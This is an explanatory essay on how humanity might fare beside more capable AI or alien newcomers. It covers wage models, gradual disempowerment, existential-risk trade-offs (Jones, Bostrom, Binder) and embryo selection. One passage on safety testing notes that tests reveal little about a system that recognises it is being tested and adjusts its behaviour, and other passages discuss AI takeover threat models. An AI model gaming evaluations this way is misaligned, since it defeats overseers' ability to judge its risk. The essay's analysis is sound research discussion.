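Horses were expensive to keep because they needed land. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, working animals on farms ate the output of about 22 percent of American cropland between 1880 and 1920, and those in cities and mines ate the output of another 5 percent. A farmer who replaced horses with a tractor could use the land that had fed them to grow crops to sell. Horses could still pull a plow as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

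A common reply is that technology lowers prices, leaving consumers more money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* objects that the same reasoning would have implied a steady supply of oats and apples for horses. *You are not a horse* answers that people do many more kinds of work than horses, which basically had one job. It argues that demand for human labor could reach zero only if none of the money anyone spent paid for human work at any stage of production.

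Whether demand for a population's work will reach zero is a demanding test, because the population can lose most of its livelihood long before then. A few million horses still had work in 1958. The better reply to the comparison with horses is that people can own things and vote. Horses had no share in the savings from tractors, and their owners decided how many to breed.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

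Economists have modeled what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks that the economy needs in combination, so that a shortage of one holds back the rest. Machines can do the simpler tasks and people can do any of them. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machines, L the amount of labor, and A the general level of technology. With the values they use in their simulations, output while human labor is scarce is

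Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

They start with A = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1 and Φ at about 61 percent. A worker earns the output that one more unit of labor would add. If machines learn more tasks but nobody builds more machines, the formula gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
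| 75% | 2.71 | 0.92 | 34% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by almost a third while wages fall by almost two thirds. Wages finish falling when machines can do 82 percent of tasks, well before they can do everything. By then, too few tasks need a human to employ everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they earn only what it would cost to have a machine produce the same output.

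Building more machines pushes wages up again because it makes the remaining human tasks relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. When machines take over the remaining tasks at 1 percent a year, investment keeps pace and wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before that point. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but the rest are hard to automate, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year.

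Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. If these account for a tenth of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, because the shortage discourages people from building more machines. Society could reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests. Reserving enough of them would keep wages growing but reduce output somewhat.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages settle in the long run. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does all of it. Some supplementary work may stay with people because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

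Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power that it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of computing power. A worker whom c units could replace earns A × c. If a computer that could do a lawyer's most difficult work rents for $2 an hour, no lawyer can earn more than $2 an hour. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would replace them.

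Human income as a share of the total is

C / (Q + C).

The human contribution stays roughly fixed while computing power grows, so the human share of the economy goes to zero. If computing power doubled every year, that share would fall from one half to 1 percent in less than seven years. Wages would not fall during those years. The share would shrink because the rest of the economy would grow about a hundredfold.

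Ricardo's principle still holds in this model, but it guarantees very little. When the newcomers' economy is large enough to produce everything, their costs set all prices. The human farmer in the earlier example could then sell each basket for 5 designs and earn 20 designs a day, the most that the work is worth to a newcomer. That wage is high for the example, but it stays at 20 however rich the newcomers become.

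Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce things in the old way. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing power at all, so this need not contradict the collapse in the table. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers with no machines would earn 0.5, the same as after the collapse. Today's workers earn more than that because machines already do much of the work and the rest still needs people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make the related objection that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. The no-AI zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

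Two replies suggest that human labor could keep its value for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers keep a positive share of income if some essential physical tasks always need people, however much computing power there is. That protects workers only as long as robots can't do those tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to decide what AI should do, check the results and take legal responsibility for them. But people can check only what they understand or can test in some simpler way, so a wide capability gap would threaten this work too.

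### Who owns the machines

All these models calculate wages, but a person's income also depends on what they own. In the last row of the table above, somebody with an equal share of all the machines would have an income of 2.80, compared with 2.14 at the start. Somebody with no machines would have 0.50, compared with a starting wage of 1.40. Because of comparative advantage, that person could still find work, but the pay may not cover food.

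Humans' share of the gains would depend on whether the more intelligent species arrived from space or emerged from human technology. Aliens would own their labor and whatever they built with it, so humans would receive only wages and rent. AI systems now belong to companies, and everything they earn goes to human shareholders. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

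*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that a "small sliver" of the growing output would be enough to compensate workers. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year. After ten years at that rate, 13 percent of output would cover all the wages people earned at the start, and after twenty years 2.4 percent would. The owners of capital could easily afford these payments, but the recipients would have no work to withhold if the payments stopped.

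### Losing influence without an attack

Governments have always depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled work, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence does as much as voting to keep institutions serving human interests. If AI became a cheaper and better substitute for people, the dependence would disappear, and humanity could lose control of its future without any AI attacking or plotting.

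They expect competition to drive the process. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. Companies that have replaced their workers use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and becomes their friend or partner. In the past, a harmful ideology weakened the communities that adopted it, which limited its spread, but AI could keep spreading an ideology even if it ruined its human followers.

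In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the worse outcome, competition from AI activities raises the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

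Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' labor. Saudi Arabia and Oman are closer to the milder outcome, since average incomes are high, although citizens have little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, wrongly groups them with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may survive the change.

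*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that all humans would lose power. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own them. If AIs do earn wages, copying them would soon drive those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. The heads of governments and AI companies would foresee the danger and have truthful AI advisers to help them avoid it. The essay instead expects a few people to hold most of the power. It estimates that, if AI does what people intend, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also expects that a slow loss of power would leave time to respond.

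Most people would find this only slightly reassuring, since they would lose their influence either way. Formal ownership may also protect the few owners less than the essay suggests. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution rather than by quiet drift. People who live entirely on shares also depend on the government to keep enforcing their property rights, because they have no wages to fall back on after a theft.

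Good advice might not be enough even for those in power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the argument imagines neighboring states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. He thinks the disagreement is about whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once, and he isn't certain of the answer.

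Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual account describes a society sliding toward disaster with hardly any opposition. The account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict over AI to begin before AI can replace people, and perhaps to cause more disruption than the technology itself.

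Opposition is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it can fail. Māori protested against land sales for decades while the sales continued. Opponents of AI would have the best chance while strikes and boycotts still hurt, but that is also when the benefits of AI are growing and the losses are hardest to see.

### Answers that nobody understands

Newcomers could also answer scientific questions, as an OpenAI model has already done with the Navier–Stokes problem. But many mathematicians want more than right answers. In June 2026 a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Harris (2026) explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* why he helped write it. The primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and he thinks that claims about AI, amplified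 by industry publicity, distort people's picture of that goal. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Fields Medalist Terence Tao has warned that mathematicians face their worst danger in more than a century and need to rethink what their work is.

Famous problems have often been useful because of the ideas people developed while trying to solve them. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, helped create modern algebraic number theory. If a machine supplies the proof first, mathematicians may have less reason to develop such ideas, and students lose problems to learn from. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls the results machines produce the residue of mathematical work rather than its product. He also blames mathematicians, who rewarded one another for the residue long before AI.

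The mathematicians behind the declaration also worried about secrecy. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year after that to publish the system's methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

According to the University of Edinburgh, even these critics say in the declaration that AI offers major opportunities if people make clear choices about its use. Mathematicians can learn that a statement is true from a proof nobody yet understands, so they can stop looking for counterexamples and start looking for a reason. They can also study the proof itself. In other fields, an unexplained answer can be useful for a long time. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works.

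The mathematicians' worry becomes more serious as the capability gap widens, because the newcomers might have explanations that no human could follow. People might also stop training for work in which they could never compete, much as in the demoralization scenario. If the newcomers left or stopped cooperating, people could keep using a vaccine recipe, provided that enough of them still knew how to make the vaccine, but they would lose any forecasting service that only the newcomers could run.

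## Weighing early benefits against later danger

Suppose that living beside the newcomers would make people safer for, say, two centuries and more vulnerable after that. Whether to accept this arrangement depends on how long the safer period lasts, how dangerous the later period is, and how much the people deciding care about those who will live through the danger.

### Two hundred safe years

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Without contact, humanity faces a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The newcomers remove these dangers and cause no others for 200 years, the length of Heilman's good period. After that, the newcomers themselves create a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year.

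Contact could make humanity safer at first but put it in more danger later. In an illustrative model, humanity's risk of extinction without contact is about 0.1 percent a year, so its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−0.001t). With contact, there is no risk for the first 200 years and a risk of about 0.5 percent a year after that, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−0.005(t − 200)) once t exceeds 200. Under these assumptions, contact improves humanity's chance of surviving any period shorter than 250 years and reduces its chance of surviving a longer one.

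| Year | Chance of survival without contact | Chance of survival with contact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% |
| 200 | 82% | 100% |
| 250 | 78% | 78% |
| 300 | 74% | 61% |
| 500 | 61% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2% |

The survival curves with and without contact cross in year 250, when 0.001t = 0.005(t − 200). Everyone alive at the start is safer with contact, and so are their descendants for more than a century. Contact makes generations after year 250 less likely to exist.

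If every year of human survival counts equally, contact is a bad bargain. Humanity lasts 1/0.001 = 1,000 years on average without it, and 200 + 1/0.005 = 400 years with it. But someone might give distant years less weight, discounting them at a rate ρ per year. Let L be the length of the safe period, a the hazard rate without contact, and b the later hazard rate with it. Contact is then better if

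e^(−ρL) < a(ρ + b) / (b(ρ + a)).

In the example, this holds for any discount rate above about 0.57 percent. At that rate, a year two centuries from now counts about a third as much as the present year.

| Safe period | Later hazard per year | Year when the chances are equal | Average survival with contact | Contact is better at discount rates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.5% | 250 | 400 years | 0.57% |
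| 50 years | 0.5% | 63 | 250 years | 3.0% |
| 500 years | 0.5% | 625 | 700 years | 0.11% |
| 200 years | 0.2% | 400 | 700 years | 0.20% |
| 200 years | 2% | 211 | 250 years | 1.0% |

Someone who counts all years equally should accept contact only if the safe period lasts more than 800 years or the later hazard is below 0.125 percent.

The example also assumes that the danger never ends. If it fell back to 0.1 percent after less than 50 years, humanity's chance of survival would stay permanently higher with contact than without it. Heilman expected humans to catch up around the time the danger began, so his optimism is consistent with caring about distant generations.

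The later danger might depend partly on what technology humans leave within the newcomers' reach. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) treats a superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilization with existing technology. If 3,000 molecular biologists can already do so, one more actor shortens civilization's median lifespan by 28 days, which implies a median of about 230 years. By the same arithmetic, a million copies acting independently would reduce the median to about eight months, and newcomers who invented their own weapons could reduce it further.

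### How much risk extra growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built a model to compare the wealth AI might create with the chance that it kills everyone. He describes the simpler version as a way to study this trade-off rather than settle it. In that version, each year people use the AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent but carries a chance δ of extinction. Jones tried values of 1 and 2 percent for δ, and admitted that he had made them up.

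The model also needs v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year on average, so v is about 6. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

If δ is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and people should stop at once. If δ is 1 percent, they should continue until v reaches 10. The value of v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

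How fast it rises depends on γ, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones measures the value of a year by

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which counts as zero. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c. With δ at 1 percent, the results are:

| γ | Best time to use the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
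|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life has an upper limit. If today's average American consumption is 1, a year of life at that level is worth 6, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7. People at today's average already have six sevenths of the maximum, so they should not risk much to gain the rest.

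In the fuller version, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI and have faster growth afterward. They should adopt it if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is the total welfare of everyone who will live, with later years discounted. Jones also considered AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

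| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because a person with plenty of money can still enjoy another year. With a discount rate of 1 percent, halving a 1 percent annual death rate raises the value of a life from 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years to 1/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67. That alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent. Greater wealth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points when γ is 2 or 3.

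Caring more about the future can raise or lower the highest extinction risk worth accepting for AI. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces this cut-off from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double. The second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever, so that future generations either live longer or miss out permanently. If they could get the same medicine fifty years later at a much lower risk, there would be no case for accepting a 91 percent chance of extinction today.

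Jones acknowledged that delay could be better if safety research reduced the danger. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that pausing was best in some cases the original had missed.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In earlier work, Nick Bostrom emphasized the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Doing nothing is also deadly, since about 170,000 people die every day.

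His simplest calculation gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The larger figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97 percent. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

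Bostrom then lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The right-hand columns show how long to wait for different starting risks.

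| Yearly fall in risk | Best risk at launch, p* | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should accept more risk when safety research is slow, because waiting gains them little. Bostrom also tried discounting later years by 3 percent, assuming life after launch is twice as good, and valuing extra years less the longer a life already is. With all three changes, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch would still carry a risk of about 21 percent.

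He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, the risk starts at 20 percent, and the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He says the calculations alone do not support any particular policy.

The short waits depend heavily on assuming a constant death rate of 1/40, which gives the right life expectancy but means that 2.5 percent of people die during each year of delay. The real figure is about 0.8 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are far from old age. Only the death rate at the time of launch affects p*. If that rate is 1 percent, to allow for today's population aging, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, p* drops from 19 to 8 percent. The best wait from a starting risk of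 20 percent then grows from eight months to more than eight years.

The simplest calculation also assumes that everybody gets the longer life and the worst outcome is death. Readers commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to both assumptions. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Some readers also feared permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

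### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, in which only effects on particular people matter. Pummer defends a version of this view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. Unlike a drowning stranger whom someone walks past, a happy person who is never created has no complaint against anyone.

*Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) replies by imagining a world where something has sterilized everyone. People go on living, but there will be no more generations. The essay argues that the world as a whole matters, and that an outcome can be terrible even if it harms nobody in particular. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes the intuitions on both sides. Future lives could contain all the joy, knowledge and love that make present ones worth living, yet declining to create them looks like a victimless crime.

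The AI safety researcher Oliver Habryka objected that Bostrom's person-affecting premise decides the answer in advance. He argued that, under this premise, any earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for even a slight chance of living forever. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, thought the premise also misdescribed what living people care about, since they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but that it might be part of a more plausible position and was worth working out separately.

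One of Bostrom's defenders answered that most people don't act as though the distant future matters much, since they are having fewer children and burning cheap fossil fuels. He cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked about extinction in the simplest way did not consider it uniquely bad. Habryka thought this showed only that people care less about the future than about the present. He argued that almost any politician would still regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe.

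Even modest concern for future people changes Bostrom's results considerably. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. Starting from a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. Those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

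Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity as a whole. Waiting exposes humanity to other catastrophes, at a hazard rate a, while the risk from AI falls at a rate r. If a successful launch would end those other dangers, humanity has the best chance of survival when it launches at a risk of

p = a / (a + r).

With the 0.1 percent hazard rate from the first example and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, p is about 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, humanity should wait 29 years for it to fall to p. More than a billion people now alive would die during that time, so the two perspectives conflict even given the same facts.

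Another reader compared a 97 percent chance of killing everyone with the certain death of 97 percent of people, where the survivors live for 1,400 years. The two score the same in Bostrom's simplest calculation. The second choice is monstrous, but it leaves people who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that his calculation shows what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not. Jones's model also treats the two risks as equivalent, though he noted that many people feel they are different, which would justify lower cut-offs.

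Some people who give moral weight to future generations are less worried about human extinction. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that if AIs replaced humans and built an advanced civilization, the universe would still contain intelligent beings and might contain vast amounts of value. This is the universalist reasoning from the contact scenarios, but here humans are applying it. It offers little reassurance to anyone who cares about humans in particular, and it works only if the AIs' lives are worth living.

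### What people think the risk is

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* reports that in 2008, researchers who study existential risk put the chance of a superintelligence killing a billion people before 2100 at 5 percent. That is equivalent to a risk of about 0.06 percent a year. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. More than a third put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or higher.

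Pollsters usually ask the public about worry rather than probability. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. AI has improved enormously since then. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In the 2026 discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant put the risk of ruin far above 50 percent and thought that any figure below 15 percent reflected bad thinking.

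These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. Even people who agreed on 5 percent could reach opposite conclusions. A one-time risk of 5 percent is far below Bostrom's limit of 97 percent and well below Jones's limit of 29 percent for AI that lengthens lives. It is slightly above Jones's limit for AI that only makes people richer, if γ is 2, and more than five times the limit that Binder's rule gives with the numbers above.

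### Whether the decision can be reversed

Jones mentions Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), who found that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible. To see why, suppose that inviting the newcomers is worth 100 if they are friendly and −300 if they are hostile, with a 20 percent chance of hostility. Waiting ten years shrinks both values by a tenth.

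| Situation | Value of inviting them now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the invitation, and waiting reveals whether they are hostile | 20 | 72 |
| Nobody can undo the invitation, and waiting reveals nothing | 20 | 18 |
| People can expel hostile newcomers at a cost of 10, and waiting reveals whether they are hostile | 78 | 72 |

Waiting is much better in the first case because people can turn hostile newcomers away. If they would learn nothing by waiting, or could correct a mistake without much loss, they should go ahead with contact.

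Newcomers also become hardest to remove once they are numerous and people depend on them. So in the hazard example, it matters most whether people could still end the arrangement in year 199, just before the danger begins. To keep that ability, people would have to turn down some of the benefits, such as letting the newcomers run systems that humans could no longer operate.

Delay does irreversible harm too. At the present death rate, about 62 million people die in each year of delay. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the people in charge would usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

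How much people learn depends on what they do while they wait. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers repeatedly test a system, and its chance of failing each test equals its real chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk passes 20 percent. If researchers do not know which of the two they have, a single pass multiplies the odds that it is the safer one by 4.5. If the alternatives are 10 and 20 percent, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.125. Such tests can identify terrible systems, but they do little to distinguish moderate risks, where the choice between launching and waiting is often closest. They would reveal even less about a system that recognized the test and adjusted its behavior.

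Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. It might come too early to teach anyone much, or drive the work into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. A critic in the discussion replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a well-enforced one would stop progress in chips and algorithms too. This fairly answers some of the objections, but people deciding whether to attempt a pause have to consider the chance that it will fail.

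### Who can invite the newcomers

All these calculations imagine humanity making one decision. In practice a single company could build the AI, and a single government could welcome the aliens. If ten groups could each issue an invitation, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent,

assuming that they judge independently. The most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone, as with messages sent into space.

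Binder found that actors who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, so better safety techniques might not always make people safer. A company that learned to halve the risk might launch an AI it would otherwise have held back.

People would also have good reasons to disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's model with γ at 2, someone with average American consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. Someone with half the average would accept 4 percent, and someone with three times the average only 0.5 percent. Bostrom similarly expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose by gambling and less time to wait. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favor going faster, though this holds only if the benefits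 would reach them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom was appalled that Bostrom's paper did not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. But most people have no say over what an AI company launches, whereas a patient can refuse an operation.

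A world vote would be hard to organize and future generations could not take part, but it would at least stop one group from deciding alone. Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading company, which could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions without any new enforcement system. He says, however, that nobody could be sure who was ahead, and that any lead amounted to a few months. He also suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both could temporarily stop their largest training runs and let inspectors check that they had stopped.

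### Whether walling itself off would make humanity stronger

Heilman ended his comment on Dynomight's essay by asking whether walling itself off from more intelligent life would make humanity better or stronger.

The best argument for shutting the newcomers out is that it keeps other choices open. People can usually let the newcomers in later, when they understand them better, but may never be able to remove them once they are in. In the meantime, humans would continue to run their own institutions and train their own scientists. Participants in the discussion of Bostrom's paper also argued that people could still make progress without superintelligence. More limited AI could help with medicine and improve human decisions, and people might increase their own intelligence.

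The best argument against shutting out a more intelligent species is that societies often grow stronger by dealing with stronger neighbors. Japan tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and caught up with the Western powers only after it opened its ports and learned from them. Shutting the newcomers out would also leave people exposed to every danger the newcomers could have removed. If the newcomers were AI, keeping them out might require intrusive surveillance everywhere, and any gaps in enforcement would favor the least scrupulous developers.

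In the hazard example, humanity survives an average of 400 more years if contact happens now, and 1,000 if people keep the newcomers out permanently. If people instead keep them out for a century and use the time to reduce the later hazard from 0.5 to 0.1 percent a year, the average rises to about 1,180 years. If they let the newcomers in after a century without preparing, it is only about 460. A temporary delay is therefore the best of these options for humanity in the long run, provided that people use it to prepare. It would not help people now alive, almost all of whom would die before it ended.

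Whether the wall makes humanity stronger also depends on what happens on the other side. Aliens would keep learning during the century, so humans could make great progress and still fall further behind. An AI that nobody has built does not improve while people wait, so humans could narrow the gap before it exists, as long as no one builds it in secret.

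## Whether human enhancement could narrow the gap

Heilman's forecast holds only if humans can modify themselves enough to catch up within about two hundred years. Embryo selection is the only method of raising inherited intelligence that companies now sell. Parents who have several embryos choose which one to implant using polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.

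### How embryo selection works

The parents begin with in vitro fertilization (IVF). A doctor collects eggs, and a laboratory fertilizes them and grows the embryos for a few days. Technicians then remove several cells from each embryo and read its DNA at the places where people commonly differ. For each variant, a computer multiplies the number of copies the embryo carries by the variant's effect, as estimated from very large studies of adults, then adds the results to get the embryo's score. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score, and if that pregnancy fails, it tries the next highest.

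On average, the child gains this many IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo:

gain = m(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

Here n is the number of embryos, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. R² is halved because full siblings share half their variants on average, so the variance of scores within a family is half that among unrelated people.

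Among ten embryos, the highest polygenic score is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average. Selecting that embryo would raise expected IQ by about 5 points if the score predicts 10 percent of the variance in IQ, and by 11.5 points if it predicts 50 percent.

| Embryos | m(n) | Score predicts 5% | Score predicts 10% | Score predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
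| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

Selecting from more embryos soon stops helping much. Going from five embryos to ten raises the gain by about a third, slightly more than going from 100 to 1,000 does. The hundredth embryo has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and even then it usually beats the previous best by very little. A more accurate genetic score helps more, since predicting four times as much of the variance doubles the gain.

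### What today's scores can do

The figure of 11.5 points comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a genetic score that perfectly captured the effects of common variants, though no such score existed. Researchers then thought these variants accounted for half of the differences in adult intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years, but that large effects could build up over several generations.

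The independent researcher Gwern Branwen repeated their calculation in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using a dozen estimates of how much of the variation in intelligence common genetic variants explain. Based on these, the share is about a third rather than a half, which lowers the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos to 9 IQ points. Selecting with the best genetic score available in 2016 would have gained about 3 points. After Branwen allowed for embryos that are abnormal, do not survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry, the realistic gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

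Karavani, Zuk and colleagues simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults (*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, 2019). The genetic score they used to rank the embryos predicted 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five, the typical number from one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

Parents also cannot count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the score predicts 15 percent of the variance in IQ and average parents choose from ten embryos. The child's IQ would have a 95 percent chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at height in 28 large families with grown children. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child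 with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

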